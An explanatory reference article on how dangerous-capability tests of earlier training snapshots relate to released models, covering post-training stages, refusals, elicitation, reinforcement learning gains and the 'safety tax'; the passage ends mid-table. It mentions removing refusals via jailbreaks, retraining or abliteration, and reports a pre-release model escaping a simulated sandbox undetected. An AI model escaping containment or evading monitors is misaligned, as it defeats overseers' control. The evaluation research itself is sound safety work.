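# Whether earlier training snapshots understate or overstate a released model's dangerous capabilities

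## What is being compared when an earlier snapshot stands in for a released model?

AI developers test their most capable language models before release to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-protected computer systems or automate AI research. Training often continues during these tests, so testers may be examining an earlier snapshot rather than the released model, which is the version users get. A snapshot (also called a checkpoint) is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. How well a test of the snapshot describes the released model depends on what the remaining training did and on what one wants to know about the released model.

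### The order of training

Most commercial developers publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for one family of its models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Two shorter stages of the same kind follow, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet act as an assistant.

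The Olmo team began post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then used preference tuning, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a success, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. Late reinforcement learning is this kind of training near the end of development.

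For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, post-training took about 9 days out of 56, so a snapshot nine days older than the finished model would have been a base model with no post-training. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each post-training stage, and they later got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think, by running the reinforcement learning for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, says that improvements across the field since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

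Safety training teaches the model to decline or limit help with harmful requests. It is not necessarily the last step of training, or even a separate one. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train for refusal jointly with other goals.

Before release, the developer picks a release candidate, a snapshot that will become the released model if it passes the final checks. Many developers also surround the model with filters, separate programs that block a request or an answer. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two products share the same weights, but that Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Filters can account for much of what a user sees. *FUSE* (2026), which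 covers 12 commercial models, separates requests the serving system silently drops from refusals the model writes, and reports drop rates of up to 78.6%. A low score with the filters on may therefore reveal very little about the weights.

### Early versions and side branches

Developers can save a snapshot at any of these stages, so it may lack much of the reinforcement learning or only small corrections from the last days of training. OpenAI (2024) ran the dangerous capability tests for its reasoning model o1 on a "near-final checkpoint" and released a later version. The company reported that the training in between made the model better at following instructions and keeping to a format, and it judged that the earlier results still applied.

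Refusals complicate this comparison, because if a model declines to answer a question about virology, the testers don't find out whether it knew the answer. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse, for testing. When refusal training comes last, the developer can use the snapshot from just before it. When a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal together, no snapshot from the main training run is free of refusals, and, as Bowen and colleagues note, the developer has to build a helpful-only model on purpose. That model can branch off from the main run early and miss the later reinforcement learning, or it can branch off at the very end.

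*Apertus 1.5* (2026) tests each release candidate alongside an "abliterated" version, one with the refusal behaviour removed from its weights, in the areas where malicious use is a concern. Anthropic tests many snapshots of each model. For Mythos 5.1, its red teamers, experts who try to draw dangerous help out of a model, generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot that the company considers representative. This snapshot lacks both the released model's later training and its refusals, so a difference in score between the two combines both effects.

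OpenAI distinguishes post-mitigation models, which have the safety training required for launch, from pre-mitigation models, which are research versions without it. OpenAI states in the o1 system card that its pre-mitigation models went through different post-training procedures, so they are not simply earlier snapshots of the released model.

Removing a model's refusals can also be incomplete or have side effects. Anthropic found that its helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspected that some faults its red teamers recorded, such as overoptimistic plans and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Testing a helpful-only model can therefore understate the released model's capabilities.

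### Thresholds and rule-outs

A dangerous capability test uses tasks that stand in for harmful work, such as finding the mistake in a failed virology experiment or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Developers compare the results with a threshold, which *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes as the specific level at which a capability becomes dangerous. The threshold can be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or a comparison with people of a given skill level.

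Company policies mostly define their thresholds in words. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and for individual tests it sets scores, such as that of a good human expert, that indicate a model may have reached a level.

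A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. This is hard to show because a low score counts only if the test would have revealed the capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its then unreleased model Astra. Early tests had not proved that the model was above the threshold, but it performed too well for the company to conclude that it was below. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that current tests in general are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

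When ruling out a dangerous capability, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. A test is conservative if any error in it makes the released model look more dangerous than it is.

### Score, capability and propensity

A test of an earlier snapshot may misjudge the released model's measured score, its underlying capability, or both. The measured score is what a test records when testers ask their questions openly and count refusals as failures. The underlying capability is the score the model would reach if testers brought out its best performance and it refused nothing.

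The measured score is the better guide to what an ordinary user would get. The underlying capability matters once someone gets past the refusals, and Bowen and colleagues list several ways to do so. An attacker can use a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into complying. Customers can retrain some models through the developer's service, which may undo the safety training. An insider or a thief may copy the weights. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall them.

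Two models can score about the same on a knowledge test yet differ widely in how often they help an ordinary user with unsafe requests. Bowen and colleagues gave four 2024 models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and o1 with 10–15%.

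Underlying capability also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends roughly as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would use. It cites a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible. Testers can therefore only estimate a lower bound on underlying capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

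The number of attempts a model gets changes the result. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can be much higher, and an attacker who can check the results may need only one success.

Propensity, by contrast, is what a model tends to do unprompted, for example whether an agent given an ordinary programming task starts probing other people's computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), following a distinction that Shevlane and colleagues drew in 2023, observes that completing a task reveals little about when a system will attempt it. The line between propensity and capability is not entirely clear. One draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers put refusal of dangerous requests under propensity, and refusal is a tendency, but it affects a capability test only by lowering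 the score.

### A formula for the measured score

A simple formula connects these quantities:

M = (1 − r)(C − e)

M is the measured score and C the underlying capability, both in points out of 100. The elicitation shortfall e is the number of points the testers fail to elicit, and the refused share r is the fraction of questions the model declines. If the model attempted every question, it would score C − e. It attempts only a share 1 − r, and the formula assumes that refusals fall evenly on easy and hard questions, so the model's success rate on those it attempts is the same as it would be on the full set.

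Suppose testers examine an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and the developer then adds reinforcement learning and safety training. The people who test the released model also elicit more of its capabilities. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Underlying capability C | Shortfall e | Refused share r | Measured score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Released model | 68 | 4 | 0.3 | 44.8 |

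The earlier test score of 50 overstated the released model's score by 5.2 points but understated its capability by 18 points.

The checkpoint-to-release gap is the released model's value minus the earlier snapshot's, so a positive gap means that the snapshot understates the released model. Here the gap is −5.2 in measured score and +8 in underlying capability. The remaining 10 of the 18 points are capability that the first testers failed to bring out, and they would have missed it even if training had stopped at the snapshot.

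Whether the released model scores above or below the snapshot depends on which questions it refuses. Without refusals, it would answer 64 of 100 questions correctly, but it refuses 30. If those 30 are a representative sample, it loses 19.2 correct answers and scores 44.8. Its score could be as high as 64 if it would have got all 30 wrong anyway, or as low as 34 if it would have got them all right. The snapshot's score of 50 lies within that range. There is no strong reason to assume that refusals are spread evenly, because safety training targets the most hazardous questions, which may well differ in difficulty from the rest.

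OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a score. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately limited answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, from 38 right answers to 54. Leaving out the 16 added answers, which assumes Astra would have done as well on them as on the rest, gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, handles refusals in this second way and calls the result "refusal-corrected" accuracy. OpenAI's indicative threshold for the test is 80%, so the raw score alone would have pointed to a rule-out, but both corrected scores are above the threshold.

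## How much capability does late reinforcement learning add?

If a developer keeps training a model after testing it, reinforcement learning is the part most likely to make the model more capable. Developers who publish scores for successive snapshots report gains of between almost nothing and more than 30 points, and losses on some tests. Most of these scores are for mathematics, coding and instruction following. There is much less public evidence on hacking, and hardly any on biology.

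### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The researchers gave a base model problems whose answers a program can check, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. One rule rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer, and another rewarded it for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The training program then compared each attempt with its group:

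A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The model becomes slightly more likely to do whatever the right attempts had in common. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, and limited how much a single step could change the model.

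If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues dropped such groups when they trained Olmo 3. The model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it. This is a reason to suspect that the method mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, although a model that improves on easier problems may then begin to solve harder ones.

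A model may score higher after this training because it has gained new problem-solving ability, because it has become more reliable at problems it used to solve only occasionally, or because it follows instructions better, puts its answers where the grader looks for them and makes fewer mistakes when it calls a tool. OpenAI gave the third explanation for the late gain in o1. In the formula for the measured score, new ability raises the underlying capability C. Better formatting mostly reduces the shortfall e, because testers could have got the same answers out of the snapshot with a better prompt or a more forgiving grader. Whether greater reliability counts as a rise in C or a reduction in e depends on how many attempts the testers allow.

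Better formatting can account for most of an apparent gain in capability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares strict scoring, which requires the right tags, with lenient scoring, which does not. In short training runs, most of the improvement was in formatting. Lenient accuracy rose clearly, from 30.0% to 40.8%, only when training continued for 2,000 steps.

### Scores from one snapshot to the next

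The best-known training curve comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the rise came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, giving the model more room to reason.

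This is an extreme case, since a developer would be unlikely to run its final safety tests on a base model. R1-Zero is also not an early snapshot of DeepSeek-R1, the company's main reasoning model, which went through its own sequence of training stages. The last of those stages is a better guide to what a late test might miss. It consisted of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The model's score rose from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME 2024 and from 71.2% to 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, and the share of real software faults it could repair rose from 45.6% to 49.2%. The gains were larger in programming contests, where its rating rose from 1746 to 2029, and on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers, where its score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek attributes the small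 gains in mathematics and coding to the large amount of reinforcement learning in earlier stages.

Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because Ettinger and colleagues released the snapshots as well as the scores. They first released their largest reasoning model, Think, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. A longer run took it to 2,300 steps and produced Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Test | After imitating example answers | After preference tuning | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
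|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

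A test at 750 steps would have understated the later model's scores by 5.6 points in mathematics and 20.5 in following precise instructions, but the programming scores were almost identical. The team stopped at 2,300 steps because it lacked computing power, and performance had not levelled off. Scores on the team's safety tests also rose between the two versions, from 68.8 to 83.6, although its list of reinforcement learning data has no category for safety. Late reinforcement learning can evidently change how a model responds to harmful requests even when it isn't designed to.

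The gain also depends on what the snapshot can already do. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without long written reasoning, scored 23.3% on AIME 2025 after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning raised that by 34.6 points, to 57.9%. The Think model had already learned by imitation to reason at length, and had less room to improve.

Reinforcement learning is not always the last stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the snapshots that the developers of Apertus 1.5 published for its 8-billion-parameter version, in which preference tuning and a final alignment stage came after reinforcement learning. Knowing a snapshot's age in days is therefore of little use without also knowing which stages followed it.

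### How much reinforcement learning current models receive

*How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost of training the first reasoning models. Developers have since moved much more of their effort to this stage, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains were coming from more reinforcement learning. The trend may continue. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to smaller training runs and predicts that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget.

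The leading American companies do not publish full training curves, but the Chinese company Xiaomi does. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports on two models that went through large-scale reinforcement learning after only a short stage of imitation. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts and roughly 3 billion tokens. This training cost $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. On DeepSWE, a test of long software development tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7.

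Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 steps. If the rise was spread evenly, Pro gained about half a point per step, so a snapshot from a few steps before the end would score only slightly lower than the final model, and one from halfway through would score about 7 points lower. The actual scores rose and fell between snapshots, so an earlier snapshot might even score higher than the next one.

Better handling of familiar tools cannot explain all of this. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model with four simple harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands), then tested it with three that were not used in training. Its average pass@1 with those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

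### Skills that decline

Late training sometimes lowers a score. In the Olmo 3 table, factual recall fell from 37.0 after preference tuning to 30.9 at the end of training, and the rating for chat answers fell by 9.5 points. Repeat runs of the factual recall test typically differ by about 0.2 points, so that drop is far too large to be noise. The drop in graduate-level science from 58.1 to 56.7 could easily be chance, since repeat runs of that test vary by about 1.5 points.

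Reinforcement learning can raise one model's score and lower another's, even within the same family. Ettinger and colleagues used LitQA2, a set of questions about biology papers, to test how well the Instruct models use search tools. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 43.3 to 38.2, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 53.3 to 55.6.

Some capability losses come from imitation training rather than reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained a late snapshot of R1 to imitate a broader set of example answers, its score on a Chinese knowledge exam fell from 91.9 to 86.4, and the final reinforcement learning restored it to 91.8. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that imitation training lowered a model's scores on general tests by 4–8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Developers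 may also accept a loss on purpose. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at solving problems.

Scores on tests of obscure facts may therefore change differently during late reinforcement learning than scores on tests of long reasoning. Some biology tests depend on recalling obscure facts, so an earlier snapshot's scores on them could overstate the released model's capabilities, even apart from any effect of refusal training.

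### Hacking and biology tests across stages

Few researchers have tested successive snapshots for dangerous capabilities. The available studies of hacking mostly use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string of text by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program.

Reinforcement learning on a specific skill clearly helps small models with that skill. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model went from solving 10% of its training challenges to 30%. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a security model before and after reinforcement learning. The model gained 5.8 points at tracing vulnerabilities to their root causes, 6.0 at predicting the type of weakness and 9.7 at identifying attack techniques. These tests measure analysis,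 which is useful to both defenders and attackers, and the gains do not show that the model became better at breaking into systems.

Most late reinforcement learning covers general coding, and its effect on hacking ability is harder to predict. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models that share a starting point but received different further training. After coding-focused training, results on capture-the-flag challenges ranged from substantially worse to clearly better. The developers' own security-focused training raised one model's score from 21.28% to 28.19%. Xiaomi's run combined both kinds of training, with 68% of its tasks in coding and only 4% in cybersecurity, and scores on the company's own cybersecurity test rose during the run.

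*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the situation in this reference. OpenAI researchers took a near-final snapshot of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company was about to publish, and gave it extra reinforcement learning to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They trained one version to solve biology problems with a web browser and to stop refusing requests. They trained the other on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

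The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On a set of written questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained one exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. The original model had never refused hacking tasks, and the extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

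The researchers had expected only modest changes, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. In the failed attacks, they found mostly general faults: the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. A little extra training on hacking did not fix these faults. Another long round of general training might well have, and developers are more likely to add that kind of training between a test and a release. The result is therefore reassuring about short, narrow training on a nearly finished model, but less so about a snapshot from the middle of a large run.

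### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that it could not already solve with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods do not. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

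With so many attempts, a model might get the right number by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that the training makes a model produce its good solutions more often, and that concentrating on these makes it lose some rarer ones.

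Other groups have found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The earlier version of the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

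The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the stage at which it starts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning after imitation training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning directly on the base model raised both. The starting stage cannot fully explain the differing results, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments.

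Other work suggests that the limit depends on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families. The researchers first located problems at the edge of the model's ability, then had a teacher guide it through them, and finally used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. The source of the new ability hardly matters for predicting what a release will be able to do, since developers can combine these methods.

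The case for new ability looks stronger for agents, which act over many steps and use what they find along the way. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, against 77 for the original. It solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. If each of those six differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. With another 100 questions that need two independent searches included, the trained model gained ten and lost two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That is some evidence of new ability, but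 the gain is small. On mathematics, which the training did not include, both models solved 84 out of 100 problems.

*KARL* (2026) reports a much larger difference for agents that search for and combine information. After three rounds of training, the model did better in two attempts than the original did in sixteen. The developers take this as evidence of new capability, but the model could also have become more reliable at tasks the original could already solve occasionally. If the original solves a task 1% of the time, it will usually fail all sixteen attempts, so sixteen attempts are too few to show whether it can solve the task at all.

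Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of extra computation at the time of use would have solved before, though it calls the data on scaling thin. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated. Most of the experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and training runs far smaller than Xiaomi's, so a finding that training added no new ability may not hold for the largest current models.

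### What repeated attempts can recover

If late training mainly adds reliability, testers can anticipate part of the gain by giving the earlier snapshot more attempts. A model that solves a task with probability p in one attempt will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 5% of single attempts, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 independent attempts. A task that looks almost impossible for the model in one attempt can therefore be feasible in ten.

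Testers have to run repeated attempts because they cannot calculate pass@10 from an average pass@1. A snapshot that solves every task 5% of the time would reach about 40% in ten attempts, while one that always solves 5% of the tasks and never the rest would stay at 5%. Extra attempts also reveal little when a model fails for the same reason each time, for example because it has not learned how to call a tool it needs.

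Suppose late training raises the chance of success on each task in one attempt from 5% to 20%. The snapshot's pass@10 of 40% is above the released model's pass@1 of 20%. But people who misuse the released model can also try ten times, which gives them an 89% chance of success. The snapshot would need 44 attempts to match that. A test with many attempts is therefore conservative only if it allows enough of them to account for both the later training and an attacker's repeated attempts.

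Greater reliability matters even more in long tasks. If an attack has 20 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore look like a large jump in capability.

An attacker's ability to tolerate repeated failures also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but so many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Late training that cut the number of attempts to a handful would remove that obstacle, even if the model didn't learn to solve any new challenges.

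## How far does safety training lower the score, and does the capability remain?

Safety training can lower a model's score on a dangerous capability test by making it refuse questions it could answer, or by damaging its ability to answer. Someone who gets past the refusals can still use the capabilities that remain, but not those the training has removed. The published evidence points mostly to refusals. Some experiments also find lost ability, but the amount depends heavily on the training method.

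### How refusals enter a score

Graders usually mark a refusal as wrong, and how much this lowers the score depends on the format of the test. A free-response question about weapons requires the model to write out what safety training teaches it to withhold, so the score can fall to zero. The released gpt-oss scored zero on such questions for this reason, and OpenAI's deep research model also fell to 0% on long-form biology questions. A multiple-choice question on the same facts requires only a letter and often reads like an exam question. Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests of their own and saw substantial refusals on only one, the written questions about attacks. The other three covered tacit laboratory knowledge, mistakes in protocols and failed experiments, which are mostly harmless topics.

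Refusals can spread to harmless questions too. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on blunt refusals and then gave them requests that sound dangerous but aren't. The 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 32.0%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's rose from 5.2% to 83.6%. A model could lose marks in the same way on a test of legitimate laboratory questions.

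As with Astra's laboratory questions, a success rate can depend on how testers treat refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how often a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 could break out of a weakly guarded simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that the model succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused. If all the remaining rounds counted as attempts, it succeeded in about 16% of all rounds. The 45% figure is the better guide to what the model can do, although the rounds it agreed to may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

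### Limited answers instead of refusals

Testers can count refusals, but this is harder with OpenAI's newer safety training, which often produces a limited answer where an older model would have declined. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI first used in GPT-5.

The older training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made the wording very important. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns by imitation to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests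 alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by the formula

reward = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low h, so it earns little. The model does best by helping as much as the policy allows.

On a capability test, a deliberately general answer can look like one from a model that doesn't know the details. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without safety training would earn 60 marks on a 100-question test, spread evenly across the questions, and that 30 of the questions are hazardous. After refusal training, it declines those 30 and scores 42. A tester who leaves out the refused questions gets 42 out of 70, or 60%, which is the original ability. After safe-completion training,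 the model answers all 30 in general terms and earns a third of its usual marks on them, for a total of 48. The raw score is higher, but there are no refusals to leave out, so the tester may take 48 for the model's ability. In the formula for the measured score, the loss now appears in the elicitation shortfall e, which testers have to estimate, instead of the refused share r, which they can count. OpenAI addressed this problem by counting limited answers as well as refusals when it corrected Astra's score, but that method requires someone to judge whether each limited answer was deliberate.

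Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two models that had a set-up like that of OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They gave the models about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. A reasoning model graded the answers for safety and graded the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2 and a partial answer 3, so the increase on malicious prompts is consistent with the model replacing many refusals with advice or partial help.

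On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The experiment shows that limited help replaces refusals, but it did not measure capability, so it does not show how much this lowers scores on a test of dangerous knowledge.

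### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

Harmless mathematics and science questions help separate ability from willingness, because a model has little reason to refuse them. If scores on these questions fall after safety training, the model has probably become worse at reasoning, or at least reasons less thoroughly.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large falls in test scores after safety training, and the effect is now usually called the "safety tax". They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. When each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a blunt refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. But its average on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before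 it learned to reason at length. Responses with long reasoning lowered the average by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered 30.8% of harmful requests harmfully. Training on the blunt refusals also lowered the graduate-level science scores of two other 32-billion-parameter models by about 15 points each.

Later work suggests that most of this loss is avoidable. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the blunt-refusal training on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose average on four tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the training responses in its own words before training on them, the average fell only to 48.7%, and the safety score was nearly as high (96.3% against 99.5%). Both versions learned to refuse, so much of the original loss must have come from the unfamiliar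 style of the examples. The short, fixed reasoning in the blunt refusals may also have taught the model to reason less before answering.

Another remedy is to limit the ways safety training can change the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same blunt refusals but froze the original weights and trained only a small addition to them. Models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with full training and kept nearly all their performance in mathematics, science and coding. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little in coding and the 8-billion-parameter model a little in mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal needs only a very simple change to the weights, and that full training also changes them in many other ways for no benefit. The method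 worked less well on a model whose main skill was following instructions, so the result may not extend to every capability.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackle the conflict between safety and reasoning during training. At each step, they calculate one direction in which to change the weights for safer answers, g_s, and another for better reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, they replace g_s with

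g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

which removes the part of the safety update that would weaken reasoning. They also mix in problems from mathematics, coding and other fields. The average of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by 0.7 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter model rose by 0.5. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Other methods that they tried on the 14-billion-parameter model cost up to 9 points. Because the training includes reasoning practice, a steady score could hide a small loss that the practice made up for.

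The table gives average scores on harmless reasoning tests. The papers use different tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Blunt refusals, all weights | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Responses with long reasoning, all weights | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Blunt refusals, all weights | 57.8 | 18.5 |
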